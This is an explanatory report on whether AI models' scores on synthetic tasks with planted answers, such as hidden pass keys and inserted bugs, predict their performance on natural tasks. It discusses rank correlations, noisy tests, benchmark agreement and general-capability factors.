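# Do scores on synthetic tasks with planted answers predict how AI models perform on natural tasks?

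## Tasks with planted answers and the natural tasks they stand in for

A planted-answer task is a test item whose makers know the correct answer without having to solve the item, because they put the answer there. For example, they might hide a number in a long text and ask for it, or break a working piece of software and ask for a fix. Researchers give these tasks to language models, the AI systems behind products like ChatGPT that read and write text and code. Usually a program called the generator produces many items by sampling templates, values or places of insertion, though some test makers plant answers by hand. A model's score on a set of these items is its synthetic score.

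A natural task comes from someone's need or work, not from a generator. For example, a lawyer may want to know what people wrote about a deadline in four hundred emails, or a programmer may need to find the cause of a crash from a crash report. Often nobody knows the answer. People choosing a model for a job mostly care about natural tasks, but planted tasks are far easier to run and mark, so evaluators use them as substitutes.

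### How to build one

The simplest of these tasks is to find a number hidden in a long text. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026), a paper on language model architecture, describes the full procedure. The generator draws a whole number between 1 and 50,000, each equally likely, and writes a line that states it twice as the "pass key" to avoid ambiguity. It then repeats a filler sentence to make a long irrelevant text and inserts the line at a random place. The prompt begins with an instruction that something important is hidden in the text and ends with a question about the pass key. The grader accepts only an exact match with the number drawn, ignoring stray spaces. The researchers ran 100 trials at each text length, with a new number and a new place every time.

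Evaluators call this a needle-in-a-haystack test. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more elaborate family of these tests. The needle is a "special magic number" that belongs to a keyword, and the haystack is either essays by Paul Graham or a few short sentences about grass, sky and sun, repeated over and over. The tests can also include needles with other keywords as decoys.

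A word problem needs one more step, because the generator has to work the answer out. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) is the model for much of this work: its researchers took questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, marked which words and numbers could vary, and wrote down the range of each and the conditions that keep the question sound. A common condition is divisibility, so that the answer comes out whole. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) prints templates of this sort in full, and in one of them the arithmetic runs backwards. Somebody sees a large sea animal with remoras (small fish that cling to bigger ones) attached to it, and the question is what percentage of the animal's length the remoras add up to. The generator picks a ratio from a short list, then the number and length of the remoras, and only afterwards works out how long the animal has to be. Say it draws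 a ratio of 10 and twelve remoras of 5 inches each. Together the remoras measure 60 inches, so the animal must measure 600 inches, or 50 feet, and the answer is 100/10, which is 10 per cent. The generator fills in a name and a species, and the result is a question about Benny and a 50-foot whale. The answer was there before the question. (Nothing in the template keeps the animals plausible. Its largest values give a dolphin more than a thousand feet long.)

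*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) plants bugs in public Python projects that pass their own tests. In one method, a program parses a function into its syntax tree, the nested structure of its statements, and makes a random change, such as removing a condition or swapping one operator for another. In another, a language model rewrites the function with a mistake in it. The researchers then rerun the project's tests and discard any change that breaks none of them. Only about 40 per cent of the random changes broke a test. Each change they keep gives them a broken program and a list of tests that any repair has to make pass. A language model writes the bug report. Yang and colleagues mainly wanted training data, but the same process can also produce test items.

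Security researchers were planting flaws in programs well before there were language models to test. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016), in *LAVA*, wrote a tool that inserts large numbers of vulnerabilities into a program's source code. They wanted to measure how many flaws a bug-finding tool misses and how many it reports falsely, which requires a list of the flaws that are really there. According to Northeastern University's *LAVA* project page, every planted flaw comes with an input that triggers it, which serves as the answer key, and ordinary inputs almost never trigger the flaw. *GraftyVul* (2026) describes an earlier tool, EvilCoder, that instead creates flaws by deleting the checks that had kept an attacker out.

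### Why evaluators want them

Test questions posted on the internet tend to end up in training data, and a model may then recall the answer instead of working it out. A generator can produce new questions whenever they are needed. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the method gained ground. *BeyondBench* (2025) defines a generator as a function that turns settings and a random seed into a problem, and reports that its own can make more than 10^18 distinct Tower of Hanoi puzzles and more than 10^20 Sudoku grids. These counts include puzzles with relabelled pegs and swapped digits, so they are better evidence against memorisation than evidence of variety. New items can also share patterns from the generator that give the answer away, as Clarke and colleagues found in a popular set of questions about cause and effect.

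Evaluators can also adjust the difficulty of synthetic tasks. *Reasoning Core* (2026) takes this furthest, giving each generator a single number that raises or lowers such things as the depth of a proof or the length of a plan. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) had models count how often each word on a list occurs in a paragraph. OpenAI's o1, a strong model at the time, did very well on the shorter paragraphs but fell below 40 per cent once the paragraphs were more than ten times as long and the list had at least three words. Adjustable difficulty is useful because a test cannot distinguish between models that all pass or all fail. To make a test harder, an evaluator with a generator only has to change a setting, while one with a fixed set of natural tasks has to find harder tasks.

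Natural tasks can also take more work to mark than tasks with planted answers. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a trial of AI systems on problems from research mathematicians, at least two experts in the relevant area of mathematics refereed every solution. Yang and colleagues made some 50,000 broken programs for $1,360 and about twenty hours of one author's time, and they can mark a repair just by running the tests.

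Planted answers are convenient, but the more serious reason to use them is that for some tasks no marker is good enough. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, ran into this problem at OpenAI when they trained a model to review code. Their human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each review, yet both models tested caught substantially more of the bugs. If the human reviews had been the answer key, a model that found a real bug the reviewer had missed would have seemed to be making it up. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code by hand and record each one. Raters then only had to check whether a review mentioned the recorded bug, and they agreed with each other more when they had such a record.

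Planted answers work even where nobody knows the true answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) uses them to test AI systems that analyse scientific data. The evaluator edits the data to support a different conclusion, keeps the question the same, and checks whether the system's conclusion changes to match. In another version, the edited data support no conclusion, and the system should detect this.

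How reliably the evaluator knows the answer depends on how carefully the item was built. Malek and colleagues note that another team's generated puzzles, published around the same time, included some with no solution. To catch such errors, *GSM-Symbolic* manually checks ten samples from each template and, at the end, reviews any question that fewer than two models got right. The last check is sensible, but it relies on models being able to solve the items, so it would stop working on the hard tests where planting answers matters most. Real code can also contain flaws that nobody planted. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which inserts vulnerabilities into code from GitHub, has to assume that the code had none to begin with, so a model that correctly reports an old flaw is marked as raising a false alarm.

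### What natural tasks have that planted ones lack

Real requests are seldom as clear as a request for a pass key. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generates assignments for AI agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. It first makes each assignment unambiguous, so that a failure cannot be the fault of the wording. It then adds complications, because real users are vague, change what they want and sometimes try to trick the system. An evaluator can therefore plant some of the complications of real use, but only the kinds she has thought of.

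Natural tasks also tend to have more than one good answer. In *First Proof Second Batch*, one system solved a problem about random differential equations differently from the human solution, and the referees were impressed. A grader that looked for the human argument would have marked it wrong. Synthetic tasks can also allow several answers if a program can check any proposed solution, as *BeyondBench* does for some puzzles. Software tests accept many different repairs, but *SWE-Proof* (2026), which deals with real software issues, warns that a repair can pass them all and still be wrong, since a test suite never covers everything. Planted bugs have the same weakness when evaluators mark repairs by running tests.

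Synthetic and natural tasks also differ in their irrelevant material. In a haystack test, the designers choose the filler. Sentences about green grass contain nothing that looks like the answer, while decoy needles resemble it in a way the designers picked. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) instead builds part of its test from transcripts of a live *Dungeons & Dragons* show, with fans' hand-made statistics as the answers. An episode runs for four or five hours, during which the players chat, argue about rules, return to an event long after it happened, and occasionally decide that it went differently. Anyone counting a character's spells has to read through all of this.

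The last difference, perhaps the largest, is that a model asked to find a pass key can assume there is one, while a security engineer opening a new program cannot assume it has a flaw. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, included tasks with and without planted flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that in the final, in August 2025, seven automated systems searched real open-source projects that contained 63 known flaws, most of them handmade for the competition. The organisers had planted nothing in eight of the 48 scored challenges. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 known flaws (86 per cent), as well as 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. A detection rate can't be calculated for the real flaws because nobody knows how many there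 were.

### Three constructions that all go by the name "synthetic"

Some tests are entirely artificial, such as the pass key in its filler text and Benny's whale. The standard example in security is the Juliet suite, which *GraftyVul* describes as a collection of template programs, each written around a single known type of flaw.

Other tests plant an artificial target in real material, so most of what the model reads is text or code that people wrote for their own purposes. Such targets include the magic number among Paul Graham's essays, the bugs in *SWE-smith*'s projects, and most of the flaws in the DARPA final. Some targets look much more natural than others. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) inserts bugs with a language model trained to imitate typical human mistakes, and these should resemble real bugs more closely than a randomly swapped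 operator does.

The remaining construction leaves the material unchanged and has a model write questions about it, so the answers are less clearly planted. If a model writes both a question and its answer from a report, the answer key reflects that model's reading of the report, which may be wrong. *Firefly* (2026) avoids this problem by collecting outputs from real online tools, having a model write a task around some of them, and copying the correct answer from the recorded outputs. A second model still rejected about half of the candidate tasks, on criteria such as whether the task was realistic and had exactly one correct answer.

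Researchers define synthetic and realistic tests differently. Hsieh and colleagues call a benchmark "realistic" if people annotated it and "synthetic" if a program generated it. Bertsch and colleagues judge separately whether the input and the question are realistic. Among the earlier tests they compare, one has realistic inputs and contrived questions, another has the reverse, and in *RULER* neither is realistic. Their scheme seems more useful because a test can resemble real work in one respect but not the other, which the label "synthetic" alone doesn't show.

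McAleese and colleagues had both bugs that contractors had inserted and bugs that occurred naturally in a model's code. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch, and the selection was skewed because the contractors had been told to prefer bugs that an AI reviewer would sometimes miss. A model would probably score differently on the two sets, but for many purposes the difference would not matter. Somebody choosing one of five models to review code can still use planted-bug scores if they are twenty points too low for all five, but not if the wrong model comes first. The important question is therefore whether the models rank in the same order on planted and natural tasks. Researchers usually express this as a rank correlation, a single number for how closely two orderings agree.

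## What it means for a synthetic score to predict natural performance

People who claim that a synthetic score "predicts" natural performance may mean that a model gets about the same score on both tests, or that models rank in the same order on both. They may also mean that the same model does best on both tests, or that a change which raises a model's synthetic score also raises its natural score. A rank correlation measures only how similar the two orderings are, and evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

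### Scores, orders, winners and improvements

Absolute scores matter to someone who needs to know whether a model is good enough. A security team that wants to find nine flaws out of ten gains little from learning that a model ranks second. Synthetic tests are poorly suited to showing whether a model is good enough, because their scores depend partly on how hard the evaluator chose to make them.

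Synthetic and natural tests can rank models in a similar order even when their scores differ. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 face recognition systems on 12 sets of computer-generated faces and 7 sets of real ones. Its strictest measure is the share of genuine matches that a system rejects when its threshold is high enough to reject every impostor. On this measure, scores on MorphFace, one of the two best synthetic sets, differed from scores on the real sets by an average of 24 percentage points, but the rank correlation between them averaged 0.79. Scores can also be close when the order is wrong. If three models score 81, 80 and 79 on the synthetic test and 79, 80 and 81 on the natural one, no score is off by more than two points, but the order is reversed.

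Somebody choosing a model mostly cares which one comes first. Two tests can rank models in nearly the same order but have different winners, or share a winner while disagreeing about most of the other models. Suppose six models take both tests, and the same model wins both, but the other five finish in reverse order on the natural test. The synthetic test identifies the right model, although the Spearman rank correlation between the two tests is −0.14.

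A developer may instead want to know whether a change that helps her model on the synthetic test will also help it in real use. A correlation across models doesn't answer this, because it compares different models, while she is comparing two versions of one model. Training on a generator's output might take a model from 60 to 80 per cent on generated word problems while making it slightly worse at questions from real users. If no other model scores close to it, its rank stays the same on both tests, and so does the rank correlation. Conversely, a new training method might improve every model on both tests even though a different model scores highest on each.

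In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found a case where these questions have very different answers. Across 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) had a correlation of about 0.5. In a selection of 188 better-known models the correlation was −0.64, and it was −0.68 among those with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. Someone replacing a small model with a large one could therefore expect both scores to rise, but someone choosing between models of similar size would probably find that the one with the higher MATH score had the lower MuSR score. Size can't fully explain the difference, because controlling for it barely changed the correlation among the 188 models. Sha and Zhao suspect that the selection of models and differences in training also played a part. These correlations don't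 show how further training would change a particular model's scores.

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the concept it claims to measure, and predictive validity if its scores forecast some outcome of interest, called the criterion. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other tasks or settings. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Leng and colleagues, 2026) treats external and predictive validity as more or less the same thing, namely whether better benchmark scores bring better results in real use. This report's question is mainly about predictive validity, with performance on natural tasks as the criterion.

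A test can predict performance (predictive validity) without measuring what it is meant to measure (construct validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on dozens of benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. BBQ may therefore predict reasoning ability reasonably well. Similarly, a planted-bug test might rank code reviewers correctly for reasons unrelated to reviewing code.

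### Three correlation coefficients

Pearson's r measures how close the scores come to lying on a straight line. If x is a model's synthetic score, y its natural score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

All three coefficients run from −1 to 1. Because Pearson's r uses the scores themselves, a single extreme model can dominate it. Suppose four good models score 90, 91, 92 and 93 on the synthetic test and 83, 82, 81 and 80 on the natural one, while a much weaker fifth model scores 40 and 30. Pearson's r is above 0.99, although the synthetic test ranks the four good models in the reverse of their natural order. Something similar may have happened with SynMulti-PIE, another set of generated faces in the study by Borsukiewicz and colleagues. On one common error measure, its average r with the real sets was 0.85, while its average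 rank correlation was −0.10.

Spearman's rho avoids this problem by replacing scores with ranks. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Kendall's tau instead looks at every pair of models and asks whether both tests put the same one ahead. With C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders,

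τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Here is an example with six models.

| Model | Synthetic rank | Natural rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. Six models make fifteen pairs, and only two of them, A with B and E with F, are ordered differently on the two tests. Tau is therefore (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. Most researchers would be pleased with either figure, but anyone who used the synthetic test to pick a model would have chosen A, even though B is better at the real work. How much this matters depends on how much worse A is, which neither coefficient measures.

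The example also shows that the coefficients have different scales. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, compared r with tau for many pairs of benchmarks and found that r was usually about 0.2 higher. On the line they fitted, a tau of 0.70 corresponds to an r of 0.81. Some earlier researchers had applied the same cut-off of 0.8 to both, so whether two benchmarks counted as agreeing could depend on which coefficient they used.

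### Too few models

The sample size for a correlation between two tests is the number of models evaluated on both, which is often very small. Generating more questions doesn't increase this number.

Fisher's approximation gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in a correlation r. It converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). A correlation of 0.8 gives a z of 1.10. With 10 models the standard error is 0.38, so the 95 per cent interval for z runs from 0.36 to 1.84, which corresponds to correlations from 0.34 to 0.95. With 35 models the interval for the correlation is 0.64 to 0.89. The rho of 0.89 in the six-model example would have an interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.99. That interval is optimistic, because the approximation is designed for Pearson's r and works less well for ranks in small samples.

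*The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) compares a new test with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and finds a correlation (rho) of 0.64 across eight models. Because the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.93, the paper does not claim external validity.

The effective number of models may be smaller still, because models from one developer often share training data and methods. If 35 models come from 10 families, and members of a family behave almost identically, the right interval is closer to the one for 10 models. Desai and colleagues had 53 models from 31 families, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole families instead of single models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) first removes near-duplicates, choosing 114 models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlate below 0.8 for every pair.

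Having many questions makes each score more precise, but possibly only for questions of the same kind. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) estimate an interval for each model's rank, from the best to the worst it could plausibly have, by counting how many other models are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. They applied this method to 15 models on MMLU. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models' ranks were clearly separated. But when they treated the exam's 57 subjects as a sample from all possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

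The same reasoning should apply to generated tests. If a test has ten thousand word problems made from twenty templates, its sample size for predicting performance on problems that fit none of the templates is closer to twenty than to ten thousand.

### Noisy tests

If the same models took a test twice, with new questions or new markers, the two sets of scores would not match exactly. Reliability is the correlation one would expect between them. Low reliability in either test reduces the correlation that an evaluator observes:

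observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities of the two scores are 0.8 and 0.7. The observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √0.56, or 0.67, so a good predictor will look mediocre. For the same reason, a test's correlation with anything else can't be expected to exceed the square root of the test's own reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) takes this rule from psychology and applies it to language models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) estimates a reliability of 0.789 for general ability scores drawn from a leaderboard. By this rule, those scores can't be expected to correlate above about 0.89 with even a perfect criterion.

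Human judgements can be far noisier. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines workers' ratings of AI output, averaged by occupation. The study repeatedly split the raters into two random halves and compared their averages across 237 occupations. The halves hardly agreed, with an estimated reliability of 0.093. Under the usual assumptions about measurement error, this would limit the ratings' correlation with a perfectly measured score to about 0.30, so a synthetic test that correlated with them at 0.25 would be close to the limit.

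Evaluators can usually make a synthetic test more reliable by generating more items. Natural tasks are harder to find, and some of their noise may be impossible to remove. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that if a task has several legitimate answers, and a marker accepts only one of them, picked at random each time, then two runs of the same benchmark can't correlate perfectly. Much of the noise in a comparison between synthetic and natural scores will therefore come from the natural scores.

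One can correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by √(reliability of x × reliability of y), as *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) does with human questionnaire data. This sometimes gives values above 1, which the study caps at 1. The corrected figure is only as accurate as the reliability estimates, so it makes sense to report it beside the raw correlation.

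### Ties and the range of models

Tests that are too easy leave several models tied at the top. A version of Kendall's coefficient called tau-b allows for ties. With P pairs in all, of which T are tied on one test and U on the other, it is

τ-b = (C − D) / √[(P − T)(P − U)]

Suppose four of six models get perfect scores on a synthetic test, and the natural test gives all six different scores without contradicting the synthetic order. The four perfect scores make six tied pairs, so tau-b is 9/√(9 × 15), or 0.77. Despite this fairly high correlation, the synthetic test doesn't help in choosing among the top four models, the only ones anyone would consider. If the four had scored 99.6, 99.7, 99.8 and 99.9, there would be no ties to correct for, but their order would mostly be luck.

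A test's power to spread models out is called its separability. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranks 21 language models by how well they judge other models' answers. On one benchmark all 21 fall within 13.5 points of each other, and on another they spread over 60.4 points. Llama 3.3 70B is fifth on the first and nineteenth on the second. The study attributes such shifts partly to the cramped scores and partly to differences in what the benchmarks measure. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks from their comparison because the best model was barely ahead of the median one. Natural tests can also become too easy: *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, once the standard set of photographs for face recognition, now gives most new systems scores near 100 per cent. (Many needle-in-a-haystack tests have had the same fate.)

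The range of models compared matters as much as the range of scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of METR's time-horizon test, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. Its results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two in the same order, so including both makes it easier for another test's results to agree with METR's. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that tests could rank some of them differently.

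Suppose synthetic and natural scores correlate at 0.9 across all models, with the same scatter around a straight line throughout. The correlation falls to about 0.72 among models whose synthetic scores spread half as widely, and to 0.46 at a quarter of the spread. The typical error in predicting a model's natural score from its synthetic score is the same in all three cases.

Whether the range of models compared should be wide or narrow depends on the decision. A company choosing among this year's five strongest models learns little from a correlation that is high mostly because it includes models nobody uses any more.

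### Benchmark agreement testing

Researchers often support a new benchmark by showing that it ranks models much like an established one. Perlitz and colleagues call this benchmark agreement testing and point out that it had no standard procedure. Some of the earlier work they reviewed had used it to argue that a synthetic benchmark could replace an existing one. They wanted to know how much the measured agreement depends on choices that researchers tend to make without mentioning them.

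Agreement between benchmarks depends heavily on both the reference benchmark and the models compared. AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. Either would have been a reasonable reference, so an author could have reported strong or mediocre agreement. The tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on which models Perlitz and colleagues included. When they drew small sets of models at random, the standard deviation of tau approached 0.25. Agreement was lower among models with neighbouring ranks, and different benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three.

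They recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range, and combining several reference benchmarks into one by averaging the models' win rates. They also recommend reporting agreement separately for small groups of closely ranked models. They would judge a new benchmark by how its agreement compares with that of other benchmarks, rather than by a fixed cut-off. Together, the changes to the models, the reference and the metric cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

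Later studies have had the same difficulties. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares its ranking of five models with those of four well-known benchmarks and reports taus of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00, which it sensibly calls descriptive. Five models make only ten pairs, so each pair that changes order moves tau by 0.2, and only three pairs separate fair agreement (0.60) from none (0.00).

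Two tests of the same skill can disagree because they mark answers differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two security benchmarks that both ask models to score vulnerabilities and identify attackers. The benchmarks' rankings of the same ten models had a tau-b of 0.29 on the first task and 0.24 on the second. The benchmarks extracted answers from the models' text differently, treated attackers' aliases differently and had incompatible scoring rules. Shared marking can also raise agreement. Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. A synthetic and a natural test marked by the same language model may therefore agree partly because they share a marker.

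Two rankings can also agree closely overall but differ at the top. Sha and Zhao's leaderboard combined six benchmarks, and they removed one that almost duplicated another. The new ranking had a tau of 0.946 with the old one, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth. When they instead gave the six benchmarks random weights, the leader changed in 38 per cent of trials.

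Natural tests agree imperfectly with one another, so it would be unfair to expect a synthetic test to agree with them better. *Benchmark^2* (2026) finds a tau of 0.99 between two tests of hard mathematics and 0.88 between two others, so the agreement we expect ought to vary with the subject. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared synthetic sets of faces against the level of agreement among real sets. On the strict no-impostor measure, each real set had an average rank correlation of between 0.58 and 0.78 with the others, so the synthetic set MorphFace, at 0.79, did as well as a real set would. Two synthetic sets whose makers designed them for testing were among the worst of the twelve.

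This standard does not explain why two tests agree. Perlitz and colleagues caution that strong models tend to be strong at many tasks, so two benchmarks can rank models alike without measuring the same ability.

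## General capability as a rival explanation of high correlations

People who report that a planted-answer test agrees with a natural one usually want to conclude more than that the scores go together. Their argument tends to run like this:

1. Models with higher synthetic scores also have higher natural scores.
2. This is because both tasks need the same specific skill, such as finding a fact in a long text or spotting a bug.
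3. Therefore the synthetic score measures that skill.

A correlation is direct evidence only for the first step. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. General capability could explain correlations between test scores in the same way that age explains this one. A model trained with more computing power on more and better text will usually beat a weaker one at retrieval, arithmetic, French and trivia. Scores on a pass-key test and on a set of questions about contracts could therefore correlate highly even if the two tests had no more in common than any other pair.

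### How much two arbitrary tests agree

Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between every pair of 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Elsewhere on the same page, Epoch AI refers to 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) Benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, therefore rank models almost as similarly as benchmarks in the same category do.

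A synthetic test's correlation with a natural task is evidence of a specific skill only if it exceeds these figures. For example, a rank correlation of 0.75 between a planted-bug test and real software work is roughly what one would expect between any two benchmarks, and slightly less than one would expect between two coding benchmarks.

The baseline will be different for other models, though. Some of Epoch's pairs may have only five models in common, and correlations between tests are higher when the models span many years. A fairer baseline uses the models in the study itself. A researcher who correlates planted-bug scores with real bug-fixing can also correlate them with scores on chemistry questions. If the two correlations are about the same, the first is not evidence that the planted bugs measure anything specific to code.

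Some of the agreement between tests may not reflect capability. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared 88 benchmarks across 32 models. Correlations between scores were almost all high, at around 0.8, and were higher still between benchmarks from the same family or with the same question format. Scores on MMLU's history questions correlated more strongly with scores on its chemistry questions than with scores on another history benchmark.

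Wu and colleagues then compared the benchmarks by the words in ordinary web text whose perplexity best predicted models' scores on each one. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a low value suggests the model is familiar with it.) On this measure, benchmarks with the same purpose had an average correlation of 0.285, and those with different purposes 0.087. Coding overlapped least with everything else. Picking a few words out of billions using 32 models is noisy, and noise lowers correlations, so the benchmarks may be less distinct than these correlations make them look. But the gap between 0.8 and 0.087 gives some idea of how much of the agreement between scores might be unrelated to what the benchmarks are meant to test.

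### Extracting a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor of intelligence, g, underlies people's scores on many different tests. Researchers now apply his approach to language models' benchmark scores.

The table has one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. She then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models when the squared weights must add up to 1. If all the weights are positive, the value of this sum for each model can serve as that model's general capability score.

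With k benchmarks, the total variance in the rescaled table is k. If the first component has variance λ, it accounts for a share λ/k of the total. The share is easy to work out when every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r:

λ = 1 + (k − 1)r

If 17 benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.73, λ is 12.68 and the first component's share of the variance is 75 per cent. Saying that one factor explains three-quarters of the variance is therefore little more than another way of saying that the tests correlate at about 0.73. Some of the share is also automatic, because even with five completely unrelated benchmarks the first component would account for 20 per cent.

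A related method, factor analysis, separates the variance in each benchmark's scores into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) prefers it for this reason, and stresses that the analogy with human testing is mathematical, not cognitive. A strong general factor shows that models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others. It doesn't show that they have a single faculty of intelligence, since more training on broader data would produce the same pattern.

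Early studies disagreed on the number of factors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and colleagues were the first to apply such methods to language models, in 2023. They found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension was the largest, accounting for 33 per cent of the shared variance. It correlated at 0.51 with reasoning, 0.43 with language modelling and 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. Ilić argued for a single general factor at around the same time. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* also describes a later analysis in which a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance.

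Ruan and colleagues (2024) took a middle position. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) explain in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that work of this kind finds a dominant first component that rises with the computing power used in training, and smaller components that researchers have interpreted as particular abilities, such as reasoning or coding.

More recent studies report larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks and found a single factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance. It chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which compares the real table of scores with random ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a share of 90 per cent for five benchmarks, well above the 40 to 60 per cent that researchers usually attribute to g in people.

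The same paper reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five benchmarks can't have 90 per cent of their variance in common if two of them are almost uncorrelated, so the high figure must depend on which benchmarks and models went into it, as any general factor does. The 0.04 correlation may be partly chance, since some of the paper's correlations rest on as few as five models.

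### Holding general capability fixed

The obvious way to deal with shoe size and reading is to compare children of the same age. Exact matches are rare among models, but a partial correlation does something similar. It estimates the correlation that two scores would have among models with equal general capability. If s is the synthetic score, n the natural score and g general capability, then

r(s,n | g) = [r(s,n) − r(s,g) × r(n,g)] / √{[1 − r(s,g)²] × [1 − r(n,g)²]}

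Suppose the synthetic and natural scores correlate at 0.80 with each other, and at 0.90 and 0.85 respectively with general capability. If general capability were the only link between the two tests, their scores would correlate at 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. The actual correlation is 0.035 higher. Dividing that difference by √(0.19 × 0.2775), or about 0.23, gives a partial correlation of about 0.15.

If scores follow a joint normal distribution, we can use these correlations to calculate how often the synthetic test puts two models in the right order. It does so about 80 per cent of the time for two models picked at random, but about 55 per cent of the time for two models with equal general capability, which is barely better than chance.

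The partial correlation depends heavily on r(s,g). If the synthetic score had correlated with general capability at 0.80 instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would have been 0.38. With only 23 models, a partial correlation of 0.15 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.29 to 0.54. Few existing studies are therefore large enough to settle the question with a partial correlation.

An unreliable measure of general capability can also make two tests appear to share a specific skill when they don't. If two tests share only general capability and correlate at 0.765, their true partial correlation, controlling for general capability, is zero. But if the evaluator's index of general capability has a reliability of 0.8, its correlations with the two tests fall to about 0.80 and 0.76, and the partial correlation comes out at about 0.40. A single exam used as a stand-in for general capability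 could easily be this unreliable.

An evaluator can also overcorrect for general capability. Epoch combines its benchmarks into a general index, whose correlations with the individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These correlations are partly circular, since each benchmark's scores go into the index. If an evaluator controls for an index that includes her own synthetic test or the natural one, she removes some of the relationship she is trying to measure, so she should leave both tests out of the index.

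If a skill such as keeping track of a long text helps with nearly every task, it will be part of the general factor, and holding that factor fixed will remove the skill's effect. A partial correlation near zero would then show that the synthetic test predicts little beyond what a general score already does, but the skill could still matter for the natural task.

### KUMO

*Generative evaluation of complex reasoning in large language models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents KUMO, a generated test of deduction. In its medical version, a model gets lists of possible diseases and diagnostic tests, and a guidebook that explains which results rule out which diseases. On each turn, the model either orders a test and sees the result or names the disease. It does well if it names the right disease, and better if it needs few tests.

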